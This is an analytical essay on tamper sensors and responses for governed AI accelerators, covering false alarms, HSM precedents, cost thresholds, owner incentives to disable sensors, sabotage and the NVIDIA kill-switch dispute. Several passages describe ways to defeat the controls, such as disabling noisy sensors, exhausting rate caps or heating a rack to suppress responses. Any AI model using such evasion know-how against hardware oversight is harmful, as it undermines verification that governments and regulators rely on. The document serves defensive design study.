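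The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, said in March 2026 that mandatory location checks might be infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the legislation, said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

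By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, along with two other export-control measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that negotiators could release the text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The final wording will determine whether it makes tamper reports compulsory.

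### What happens after a report arrives

A report leaves the chip working, so it achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it in time. The time available depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder could steal a 500-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection in under seven minutes, long before any inspector arrives. A large training run takes weeks, so even a report that arrives four days late could allow a government to intervene.

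Whoever receives a report also needs enough detail to act on it. On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Such a general statement does not help an investigator find a particular machine. A missed heartbeat would at least identify the chip and the last day it sent a signal. The investigator would still need permission to enter the building, which a foreign government may refuse.

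In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew about the tampering within days. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in February the agency's Board of Governors referred the case to the Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

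## False alarms from shipping, heat and power, and what they cost

An inspector who follows up a false report loses a day or two. If the device erases its keys or destroys itself instead, its owner loses the use of a chip that nobody attacked. The frequency of false alarms depends on ordinary events such as cold weather, flat batteries and technicians moving boards.

HSM makers have dealt with these events for many years, and their manuals are a good guide to what could go wrong with a governed chip. IBM (2021) warns in its installation manual for the 4769 that the card becomes permanently inoperable if "tampering or accident" triggers a tamper sensor in its secure module.

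### Cold and heat in transit

IBM ships its cards with the sensors already active. According to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, the newer 4770's protection starts at manufacture, so a card can destroy its secrets during shipping as well as in a server.

The cards have little safety margin against cold in transit. IBM allows the 4769 to be shipped at temperatures between −34°C and 60°C. The card erases its keys at −38°C, with a tolerance of 3°C, so a card could do so at −35°C, one degree below the shipping limit. IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)* gives the same erasing temperature for an earlier card, the 4765, but a shipping limit of −35°C, which leaves no margin. Heat is much less of a danger in transit, because it should not make either card erase its keys below 88°C.

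IBM advises customers to pack a 4769 as if for shipping whenever it might get very hot or cold, such as in an aircraft's cargo hold or a parked vehicle. The original packaging includes a cardboard box, foam and bags of isothermal gel, which the customer first keeps at room temperature. The gel slows the change in temperature but cannot prevent it, so a box left in a freezing depot for several days will eventually get as cold as the depot.

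The 4764, which is older still, had to stay above −15°C in transit, and many cities get that cold in winter. IBM's *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764; CCIN 4764)* warns that conditions outside the card's limits can activate the tamper sensors and ruin the card. One of those limits is a maximum operating altitude of 7,000 feet, slightly below the altitude of Mexico City.

An accelerator maker could copy IBM's packaging for single boards, but some AI systems travel as complete racks that weigh more than a ton. A rack that heavy cools slowly, which helps on a short flight. On longer journeys, it would probably need heated trucks and warehouses. A temperature recorder in the crate would help inspectors confirm that the cold was severe enough to explain an alarm.

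The manufacturer could avoid alarms in transit by switching on the sensors only after installation, but then anyone who intercepted the delivery could alter the chip unnoticed. A compromise would be to let the chip erase its keys in transit but to arm any destructive response only after installation. If a very cold night then set off a false alarm, the owner would have to re-enrol the chip rather than replace it.

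### Knocks, metal tools and X-rays

IBM also tells travellers to cushion the 4769 against vibration, hard blows, crushing, bending and piercing objects. These can damage the card, but IBM's list of tamper conditions does not include shock. A blow could still cause a false alarm by breaking a conductor in the mesh or shaking a battery loose.

Metal objects are a more direct danger. Batteries keep the 4764 and 4765 powered even outside a server. If the battery wiring short-circuits, the voltage drops and the card permanently erases its keys. IBM therefore tells technicians not to lay a 4765 on a conductive surface or strike its circuits with metal tools. Liquid cooling could create a similar risk for accelerators, because leaking conductive coolant might short the circuit that powers the sensors.

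The 4769 has no X-ray sensor, so airport scanners don't cause false alarms. Adding an X-ray sensor to a governed chip might catch an attacker who X-rays the enclosure before drilling into it, but the chip would then need a way to pass through airports and customs without erasing its keys.

### Dead batteries and botched replacements

The 4769 gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts. In the installation manual, IBM calls the batteries dead below 2.0 volts, but the card's security policy puts that limit at 2.4 volts, so a careful operator would plan for 2.4 volts.

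How much notice a low-battery warning gives depends on the type of battery. The cells in Thales's Luna backup HSM hold a constant voltage until the very end of their life and then discharge very quickly, according to Thales's *Backup HSM Installation, Storage, and Maintenance*. The device has no low-battery indicator. With cells like these, operators would do better to replace batteries on a fixed schedule than to wait for the voltage to drop.

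Replacing the batteries is risky too. On the 4769, a technician takes the card out of the server, powers it through a USB cable, checks for a green light and then changes both batteries. If the cable comes loose at the wrong moment, the card loses power and erases its keys, and inserting a battery backwards can have the same result. IBM's *Disabling the cryptographic coprocessor on a type 4764 card* describes removing one battery and then the other as the official way to permanently disable that older card, so a technician who forgets the backup power when changing the batteries performs the same steps by mistake.

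Even a low error rate would matter in a large fleet. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each need a new battery every five years. Technicians would replace 20,000 batteries a year, and if they got one in 200 wrong, 100 chips a year would lose their keys.

This mistake is much easier to recover from on Thales's backup HSM. Removing or draining the battery counts as a tamper event and deletes a key that the device needs, but the HSM rebuilds that key from stored portions once the user inserts a new battery and logs in. A governed chip could recover in the same way only if someone other than the owner controlled the stored portions. Otherwise the owner could drain the battery, alter the hardware while the sensors were off, and then log in as usual.

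### Moving a board without erasing it

Some HSMs treat removal from the computer as an attack. Thales's ProtectServer PCIe 2 erases all its keys, settings and user data when someone pulls the card out of its slot, according to the company's *Tampering or Decommissioning the HSM*. It does the same when someone opens the computer's case, if the customer has connected a switch that detects this.

Customers can normally set up a ProtectServer again after an erasure, which they cannot do with IBM's cards. However, the erasure does not remove software modules that the customer has added to the HSM. If one of these modules changes how users log in, nobody can log in again and the HSM has to go back to Thales. The maker of a governed chip should therefore test recovery with all the software that owners might have installed.

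To let customers move a card safely, Thales provides a transport mode. Thales' *Using Transport Mode to avoid a board removal tamper* describes three settings for the newer ProtectServer 3:

| Setting | What happens when someone removes the card | When the setting ends |
|---|---|---|
| No transport mode (default) | The card erases its keys and settings | When an administrator changes it |
| Single | Nothing | At the next reset or power cycle |
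| Continuous | Nothing | When an administrator changes it |

Transport mode on the ProtectServer 3 suspends only the removal trigger, and the HSM still responds to a physical attack. On an older model, the ProtectServer External 2, transport mode also disables the key switch that staff use to erase the HSM deliberately, according to the earlier edition of Thales' *Using Transport Mode to Avoid a Board Removal Tamper*. Staff who wanted to erase that model in an emergency during the move would need another method.

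Single mode is safer than continuous mode because nobody has to remember to switch it off, but it can end too early. If a technician tests the card in another computer on the way, turning that computer on restores the default setting, and the card will erase its keys when the technician removes it.

Thales lets the HSM's administrator choose the setting. On a governed chip, permission should come from a regulator or another outside party. The permit could name one chip and one journey and expire after a few days. The chip could then remain unable to compute until it passed a location check at its destination. Its other sensors would stay on during the journey, so transport mode would not prevent a false alarm in a cold cargo hold.

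Thales also offers a Secure Transport Mode, which temporarily locks an HSM so that the owner can check on arrival that nobody modified it on the way, as Thales' *Securely Transporting a CipherTrust Manager k570 Appliance* explains. A governed chip could use both features, one to prevent a false alarm during the move and the other to detect a real attack.

### Cooling failures

Accelerators would be more prone than HSMs to false alarms from heat. The 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, yet IBM specifies a minimum airflow of 300 feet a minute over its secure module. A current accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much. If a cooling pump failed and all that heat went into a kilogram of copper, the copper would warm by about 3°C every second.

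Even after the processor shuts down, heat already in the metal would keep spreading and might set off tamper sensors that the designer had placed somewhere cooler and set to a lower temperature limit. Designers would have to test for this by cutting off the cooling while the chip runs at full power.

### The health card's lost root key, 2009

In 2009, while Germany was preparing an electronic health card, a power fault caused the project to lose its secret root key. This key was at the top of the chain of digital certificates that the cards relied on, and without it the operators could no longer issue certificates under that root.

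The best account of the cause is in the newsletter of Secorvo (2009), a German security consultancy. The root key was in an HSM, and a company called D-TRUST was responsible for the certificate service. The HSM registered problems with its power supply as an attack and erased all its keys, which had no backup. D-TRUST had to create a new root certificate in early July, and several hundred sample cards needed replacing.

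On July 15, gematik, the company in charge of the health card project, announced that the security mechanisms for root certificates were effective, which was true in a narrow sense. Secorvo commented that the project should have either kept its test key in ordinary software or rehearsed the full production setup, including backup and recovery.

Other accounts from that month agree on the loss but give less detail about its cause. In *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2009) reported only that the HSM had failed. In the same discussion, Kelm (2009) noted that the operators kept stressing that it was a test environment with "a few hundred test cards". None of the three accounts describes the power problem in detail, so it is unclear whether a wider voltage limit would have prevented the loss. Secorvo also recalled that a worldwide banking network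 had lost its root keys in the same way almost ten years earlier, shortly after it began operating.

The damage might have been manageable even with real cards in use. In the same discussion, de Weger (2009) pointed out that existing certificates would remain valid. The operators would have to create a new root and send it to every user, which could be expensive. If they had also used the lost key to cancel certificates, they would need another way to do that, so de Weger suggested giving the job to a separate authority with its own key.

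Schiller (2009) described how American universities had protected their shared root key against such a loss. They generated the key outside an HSM and loaded it into two HSMs. They also split it across five CDs, kept by five people, and any three CDs could restore it. A power fault that erased both HSMs would therefore not have destroyed the key.

A governance scheme could protect its central keys, including those that sign licences or registry entries, in this way. But a chip's attestation key should have no copies, so a chip that lost it to a false alarm would still have to be re-enrolled.

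### A worked example with 100,000 accelerators

The IBM and Thales manuals explain how a customer can lose a device's keys by accident but not how often customers do. The figures in this example are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

- An owner has 100,000 accelerators that cost $35,000 each.
- Each accelerator has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year.
- There is one real intrusion per year somewhere in the fleet.
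- The sensors detect 95% of real intrusions.

The fleet would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each destroyed a chip, the owner would lose $3.5 million of hardware annually, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. Ordinary breakdowns would cost far more, because 5,000 chips would fail in the same year at the 5% annual failure rate in the heartbeat example.

The sensors would also detect an average of 0.95 real intrusions a year, so about 0.9% of alarms (0.95 out of 100.95) would be real. The share is this low, even though the sensors miss only one intrusion in 20, because intrusions are much rarer than harmless faults.

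This does not mean the device should ignore its alarms. A 0.9% chance of a disaster may justify a response, depending on how much harm the response would prevent and what it would cost if the alarm were false. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that the response would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of responding by mistake. The expected benefit of responding is *p* × *L*, and the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The device should respond when

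*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the minimum harm that justifies a response:

*L* > *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

In the example, (1 − *p*) / *p* is 100 divided by 0.95, or about 105. A response is therefore worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 105 times as much harm as it costs when the alarm is false. The table applies this threshold to four responses, also assuming that re-enrolment costs $500 and that an idle accelerator loses $2 an hour in rent.

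| Response to every alarm | Cost of one mistake | Minimum harm prevented per device |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for one day | $48 | About $5,000 |
| Erase keys and re-enrol at once | $500 | About $53,000 |
| Erase keys, then wait two weeks for re-enrolment | $1,172 | About $123,000 |
| Destroy the chip | $35,000 | About $3.7 million |

The delay before re-enrolment can cost more than the inspection, so a scheme with too few inspectors could make erasure cost much more than $500.

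The table also treats each chip as working alone. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, and losing one can stop the others until the operator restarts from the last saved point. If an alarm stopped 10,000 accelerators for half an hour, the lost time would cost $10,000 at the same rent. Even a brief halt would then have to prevent more than $1 million of harm. Erasing only the attestation key might avoid the interruption if the chip could finish the job without that key, but an intruder would have a working chip in the meantime.

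A designer choosing between two responses should compare the extra benefit with the extra cost. Destroying a chip costs $34,500 more than erasing and promptly replacing its keys, so destruction is the better choice only if it would prevent about $3.6 million more harm than erasure would. If erasure already defeats the attack, as it does when a thief wants only the keys, destroying the chip prevents no further harm.

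#### How much harm is at stake?

The value of *L* depends partly on how many devices an attacker needs. If one accelerator holds a model whose theft would cause $1 billion of harm, even destroying the accelerator is easily worthwhile, provided that prevents the theft. If an attacker needs 10,000 altered chips to cause the same harm, each chip accounts for an average of only $100,000. That is enough to justify prompt erasure, provided it makes the chip useless to the attacker, but not enough to justify destruction.

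These calculations require a monetary estimate of the harm. For a broken arms-control treaty, any figure would be highly disputable. The rule can still be used to work out how large the harm would have to be before destroying chips made sense.

#### Which assumption matters most?

The result is much more sensitive to the number of false alarms than to the quality of detection. Perfect sensors would lower the minimum for destruction only from $3.7 million to $3.5 million. A tenfold change in the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect:

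| False-alarm rate per chip per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Minimum harm for erasure | Minimum harm for destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.7% | About $5,300 | About $370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | About $53,000 | About $3.7 million |
| 1% | 0.09% | About $530,000 | About $37 million |

The accelerator's price affects only the last column, in direct proportion. At $50,000 per chip and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the minimum for destruction would be about $5.3 million.

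The number of intrusions is also very uncertain. One a year might be a reasonable estimate for a fleet whose owner obeys the rules. If the owner is the attacker and plans to open thousands of chips, most alarms could be real, and a strong response would be much easier to justify.

#### Different sensors justify different responses

Some kinds of alarm are much more likely to be real than the average across all alarms. Suppose that only two of the 100 false alarms each year come from a broken mesh, while nine out of ten detected intrusions break it. About 30% of mesh alarms would then be real, and destroying a chip after a mesh alarm would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about $82,000 of harm.

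Only about 0.1% of the remaining alarms, which come mostly from heat, cold and power, would be caused by real tampering. Destroying a chip after one of these alarms would have to prevent about $36 million of harm to be worthwhile. These figures support reserving destruction for the least ambiguous alarms, such as a broken mesh.

### When one fault sets off many alarms

The calculation so far treats false alarms as independent, but accelerators in a rack share cooling and power. NVIDIA sells racks with 72 GPUs. If the tamper response destroyed the GPU, one cooling fault that triggered it in all 72 would cost the owner $2.5 million in a few minutes, more than two-thirds of the annual loss in the example.

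Such faults could add to the 100 separate false alarms. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,390 racks. If 1% of the racks had a destructive cooling fault each year, the owner would lose another 1,000 chips, worth $35 million. That would raise total losses from false alarms to $38.5 million a year, and the minimum harm that justifies destruction from $3.7 million to about $41 million.

Shared faults also make losses less predictable, even if the average stays the same. With 100 separate false alarms in an average year, the owner would lose between $2.8 million and $4.2 million in about 19 years out of 20. If the same number of chips failed a whole rack at a time, there would be about 1.4 such events a year on average. The owner would lose nothing in about one year in four, but at least $7.6 million in about one year in six.

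A power fault could affect a much larger part of a data center. If it destroyed 10,000 accelerators, the loss would be $350 million. Even if this happened once in ten years, it would add an average of $35 million a year. The owner would also have to find 10,000 replacements, which might take months.

Alarms that arrive together can help identify the cause. If all 72 chips in a rack report rising temperatures within a minute, a failed pump is more likely than 72 separate break-ins. A designer might therefore want each chip to check its neighbors' readings before destroying itself. But an attacker who knew this rule could heat the whole rack to suppress the response, then open one chip.

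Halting the whole rack is a safer way to use this information. The chips could stop and stay locked until someone had inspected the cooling system and the enclosures, while any chip with a broken mesh would still erase its keys immediately. At $2 an hour for each chip, a day's halt would cost about $3,500. If the chips had also erased their keys, re-enrolling all 72 would cost $36,000. Both sums are small compared with the $2.5 million the owner would lose if the same pump failure destroyed the rack.

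## Incentives: disabled sensors, sabotage and resistance to kill switches

Even an owner who intends to obey every rule can have a reason to disable a chip's tamper sensors, because a false alarm could destroy the chip. At the highest false-alarm rate in the fleet example, 1% of accelerators have a false alarm each year. If each alarm destroys a $35,000 chip, the owner expects to lose $350 per chip a year, or $35 million across 100,000 chips.

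### When an honest owner keeps the sensors on

The owner will weigh the saving against the risk of punishment. Let *r* be the yearly false-alarm rate, *C* the owner's cost for each false alarm, *q* the yearly chance that inspectors catch an owner who has disabled the sensors, and *F* the penalty per chip. An owner who cares only about money keeps the sensors on when

*q* × *F* > *r* × *C*.

Dividing both sides by *q* gives the smallest penalty that works:

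*F* > *C* × *r* / *q*.

The penalty has to exceed $7,000 per chip if inspectors have a 5% chance of catching the owner, and $35,000, the price of the chip, if they have a 1% chance. Milder responses need much smaller penalties. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 1% and the costs from the fleet example.

| Yearly chance of getting caught | Minimum penalty if a false alarm halts the chip for a day ($48) | If it erases the keys, with prompt re-enrolment ($500) | If it destroys the chip ($35,000) |
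|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $48 | $500 | $35,000 |
| 5% | About $10 | $100 | $7,000 |
| 20% | About $2 | $25 | $1,750 |
| 90% | About $0.50 | About $6 | About $390 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every penalty in the table would be a tenth as large.

Some owners benefit from the sensors. Suppose an AI developer has a model worth $1 billion, and the sensors reduce the yearly chance of its theft by one percentage point. The sensors are worth $10 million a year to the developer, or $100 per chip in a fleet of 100,000. The net gain from disabling them falls to $250 per chip, and the minimum penalty needed to deter this at a 5% chance of getting caught falls to $5,000. A company that has the sensors only because an export rule requires them gets no such benefit.

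An owner might also disable only the sensors that raise the most false alarms. For example, 1,000 of the chips might be in a badly cooled hall where the false-alarm rate is 5%, so disabling their sensors would save $1,750 per chip. Inspectors who check 100 chips at random from the whole fleet have about a 63% chance of picking at least one of these. They would do better to start with chips that used to raise frequent false alarms and then stopped.

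The formula describes an honest owner. An owner who wants to hide a forbidden training run has much more to gain, so the penalty would have to outweigh that gain too.

### Bypassed guards on German machines

Factories provide evidence on how people treat safety devices that get in their way, such as a guard door that stops a lathe when a worker opens it. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed 940 people for the German accident insurers, about 65% of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of safeguards, permanently or temporarily. Of the reasons they gave, 43% concerned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output.

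The same project collected details of 202 cases in which inspectors found a bypassed guard or staff pointed one out. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of these cases. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. When workers bypassed a guard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it bypassed during normal operation in more than two-thirds of cases.

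These findings fit the formula, because the benefit of a bypass is immediate and a penalty is unlikely if the manager approves. Workers could also quickly undo about 90% of the bypasses, so an announced inspection might find very few. This supports Rehman's objection to predictable audits of exported chips.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey that the German accident insurers ran from 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The share was 33% in companies where managers tolerated bypassing and 22.9% where they did not. About 45% of respondents said that workers bypassed movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work.

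Both surveys rely on estimates, and DGUV recruited some respondents through trade fairs and social media, so the percentages are rough. They also aren't clear evidence of a decline since 2006, because the older figure counts safeguards, mainly in metalworking, while the newer one counts machines across many industries.

The rates do not apply to AI chips. A guard can slow down work every day, but a tamper sensor causes its owner little trouble until there is a false alarm. Most of the guards in the 2006 cases were also easy to bypass, while a governed chip's sensors would be inside a sealed enclosure.

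The motives for bypassing machine guards are more likely to carry over to governed chips. In DGUV's survey, 63% of respondents said workers bypass guards when troubleshooting, and about half said they do so for repairs. A technician repairing a governed chip or changing its battery would be similarly tempted to disable the sensors if a small mistake could destroy the chip. An approved service mode, in which an outside party temporarily relaxes the tamper response, would give an honest technician much less reason to do so.

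### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

False alarms also affect the people who receive them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% were false.

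Some staff respond by switching alarms off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 American hospital staff, in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal.

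It is less certain that false alarms make staff respond more slowly. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. On the general ward, only 1% of the alarms about a patient's condition called for action. Nurses there took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond when the patient's monitor had given fewer than 30 unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had given 80 or more. The study was too small to rule out other explanations, such as the nurses' workload.

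A later study by the same group found no such effect. It covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 required action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, regardless of how many unnecessary alarms had come in the previous two hours. They took only 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm, which suggests that they judged which alarms were likely to matter.

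For governed chips, the closest equivalent to the nurse is the verifier who receives tamper reports. The share of alarms that matter is similar, at 1% on the ward and 0.9% in the main fleet example, but the verifier would receive far fewer alarms. Even at an annual false-alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 chips would produce only about three false alarms a day. Fatigue is more likely if the verifier also has to deal with every missed heartbeat and low-battery warning. The later hospital study suggests that it would help to make the most serious reports, such as a broken mesh, easy to tell apart from the rest.

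A verifier may also face deliberate false alarms, which are rare in hospitals. An owner planning a real intrusion could first set off false alarms to try to wear out the inspectors.

### Sabotage through the tamper response

Deliberate false alarms do much more damage if the response is destructive. If a chip destroys itself when its sensors detect an attack, a rival company, a hostile state or an angry employee could destroy it by triggering those sensors. A saboteur who did this to 10,000 accelerators could cause the $350 million loss from the power-fault example, and a competitor might value the months of delay even more. The sabotage could also pass for an accident, since false alarms happen anyway.

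How much a tamper response adds to the risk of sabotage depends mainly on what can trigger it. An employee with access to a server room can already break servers by hand. If each chip responds only to the sensors in its own enclosure, that employee still has to tamper with the enclosures one at a time or interfere with something they share, such as cooling. A destructive command sent over a network would be far more dangerous, because one person who gained control of it could use it on every chip at once.

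The most useful defense is to use only local triggers, with no connection between the destructive circuit and the network. Triggering destruction only when the mesh is broken would also help, because a saboteur could not then destroy a whole rack by cutting off its cooling.

#### Rate limits and joint approval

A rate limit would cap the number of chips that may destroy themselves in a given period. With a cap of ten a day at each site, a saboteur could cause at most $350,000 of hardware damage a day. But an intruder could use up the cap and then open other chips without those chips destroying themselves. Once the cap was reached, chips that detected an attack would at least have to erase their keys and lock. The chips would also need a reliable way to count how many others had destroyed themselves, which would mean connecting the destructive circuit to a network after all. Rate limits suit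 remote commands better, such as an order to halt.

Several parties can jointly control the rules behind a tamper response, even if the response has to finish in a millisecond and they cannot approve it together. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require approval from different parties. Changing the sensor limits that trigger destruction could require every party's signature, while a routine correction could need fewer.

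#### A compromised controller

The guarantee processor might be compromised. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could run the same instructions on several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and compare the results. They warn that this may increase the risk of a single compromised processor sabotaging the chip. Two processors that disagree leave the device without a majority, but with three and a majority vote, one faulty processor can neither trigger a response nor block it.

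Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a two-processor design for rival blocs of countries. Each bloc makes one processor, and the device locks down if the two processors' outputs differ. Either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor misbehave. This may be acceptable if the lockdown is reversible, but a destructive lockdown would let each bloc destroy the other's accelerators.

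Each bloc could also build the protection for its rival's chips, since each would want a design that the other cannot defeat. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the secure enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. An enclosure that can destroy its contents raises the same concern, because the bloc that built it could hide a trigger in it.

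### The dispute over kill switches

Fear that a foreign power could switch off a country's chips led to a public dispute in 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip it sells in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

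The regulator's stated grounds were weak. According to the official news report in China Daily (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that the technologies for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. The report named none of the experts. Even if they were right, that would not be evidence that the H20 contained these technologies.

MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post within a week. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that GPUs should never have a kill switch. NVIDIA mainly objects that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It cites the Clipper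 Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA also objects that users wouldn't control the switch, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill does not require what NVIDIA is attacking. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". The group favors a timed location check, accurate to about 50 miles, in software that the owner would control and that could not slow the chip or turn it off.

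This answers the charge that the bill requires a kill switch, but the group goes too far when it says that the bill bans kill switches. The clause the group quotes only limits what the government can require under the act. A manufacturer could still build a kill switch voluntarily or because another law required one.

NVIDIA has since made its location software mandatory for some foreign cloud providers, as part of wider controls on chip sales that CBS News covers in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. These customers know about the software, but refusing it now breaks NVIDIA's terms.

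#### A remote switch is different from a tamper response

The 2025 dispute was about remote control, whereas a tamper response can work without any outside command.

| | Remote kill switch | Local tamper response |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A command from outside | The device's own sensors |
| Who could misuse it | Anyone who holds or steals the signing key | Anyone who can physically disturb the device |
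| How many chips one act could stop | Potentially all of them | Those that share an enclosure, cooling or power |
| Does it give a foreign government leverage? | Yes, if that government controls the key | No, unless the device has a hidden remote trigger |

An expiring licence is closer to the remote switch, because the issuer can stop the chips by refusing to renew it.

NVIDIA's objection to a single point of failure applies much more strongly to a remote switch than to a local tamper response, which has no master key to steal. Its objection about user control applies to both, because a tamper response on a governed chip would be useless if the owner could turn it off. HSM customers accept such a response because it protects their own secrets, whereas the owner of a governed chip would often accept it to reassure somebody else.

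A foreign buyer would also need proof that the response is local, since a hidden remote trigger might be very hard to find. Petrie and Aarne therefore aim for a design that has no backdoors for surveillance or control and that third parties can check. For treaties, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties review a design together and justify every choice in it, or develop a new one jointly. Either approach would address China's question about the H20 better than a manufacturer's denial, but it would be slower and require rivals to cooperate.

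### Who should pay for false alarms

Owners will resist a destructive response less if they are compensated when it is triggered by mistake. Compensation would also weaken their motive for disabling the sensors, because it reduces *C* in the formula.

**A replacement pool** would keep spare chips for owners who lose one to a false alarm. If a replacement took two weeks to arrive, a false alarm would cost the owner $672 in lost rent instead of $35,000, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the yearly gain from disabling the sensors would fall from $350 per chip to about $7, and the minimum penalty at a 5% chance of getting caught would fall from $7,000 to about $134.

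A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 1,000 replacements a year, at a cost of $35 million. If owners paid a fixed fee into a replacement pool, disabling their sensors would not lower their fee. But they would have less reason to maintain the cooling, and an attacker could practise tampering on chips that other members had paid for. The pool should therefore examine each destroyed chip before sending a new one.

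Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside the sealed enclosure, so that it would keep working after a few failed. This is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, which use a hub-and-spoke network, than in the grid networks of Google's AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routing of data. The spares would not help if a single alarm destroyed everything in the enclosure.

A warranty would make the manufacturer pay for false alarms. At $350 a year, covering a chip for five years would cost $1,750, or 5% of its price. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it, so this warranty could use up much of the budget for the whole governance mechanism. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the warranty would cost 0.5% of the chip's price.

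The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to prevent false alarms, and it is in the best position to improve the sensors. But it could also save money by making them less sensitive, so a regulator would have to test how many attacks the sensors detect as well as how often they raise false alarms.

Insurance is more useful for rare disasters, such as a power fault that destroys 10,000 accelerators, than for ordinary false alarms, which a large owner can budget for. If the insurer paid 90% of each loss, the owner's share would be $3,500 per chip. Ignoring lost rent, the minimum penalty would be $700 with a 5% chance of getting caught.

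An insurer that covers only false alarms would save money if its customers disabled their sensors, so a regulator should not rely on it to check that the sensors work. Its interests would be closer to the regulator's if it also covered the theft of model weights.

**A deposit** makes the penalty easier to collect, though it does not reduce the cost of a false alarm. The owner would pay it when buying the chip and get it back at the end of the chip's life, once inspectors confirmed that the sensors had stayed on. This is useful if the owner might go bankrupt or is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

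Without compensation for false alarms, the deposit would have to be $7,000 per chip, or $700 million for an owner of 100,000 chips. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, the deposit would cost the owner $35 million annually, as much as the false alarms themselves. With a replacement pool, a deposit of $134 per chip would be enough, or $13.4 million in total.

**Treating a silent sensor as a tamper event** makes it harder to disable sensors unnoticed. The chip could include the state of every sensor in its heartbeat, so the verifier would know within a day if one stopped working. If this raised the chance of catching the owner from 5% to 90%, the minimum penalty would fall from $7,000 to about $390, even without compensation. DGUV's respondents favored a similar approach for machines. Asked how to prevent bypassing, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, which include controls that detect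 a bypassed guard.

Sensors also fail through wear, so the response to a sensor that stops reporting should be mild. Suppose 2% of chips lose a sensor this way each year. In a fleet of 100,000, destroying those 2,000 chips would cost $70 million, while halting each of them for two weeks until an inspector came would cost about $1.3 million. The halt would still deter an owner from disabling a sensor on purpose, because the owner would lose $672 in rent per chip, nearly twice what they would save in a year by avoiding false alarms.

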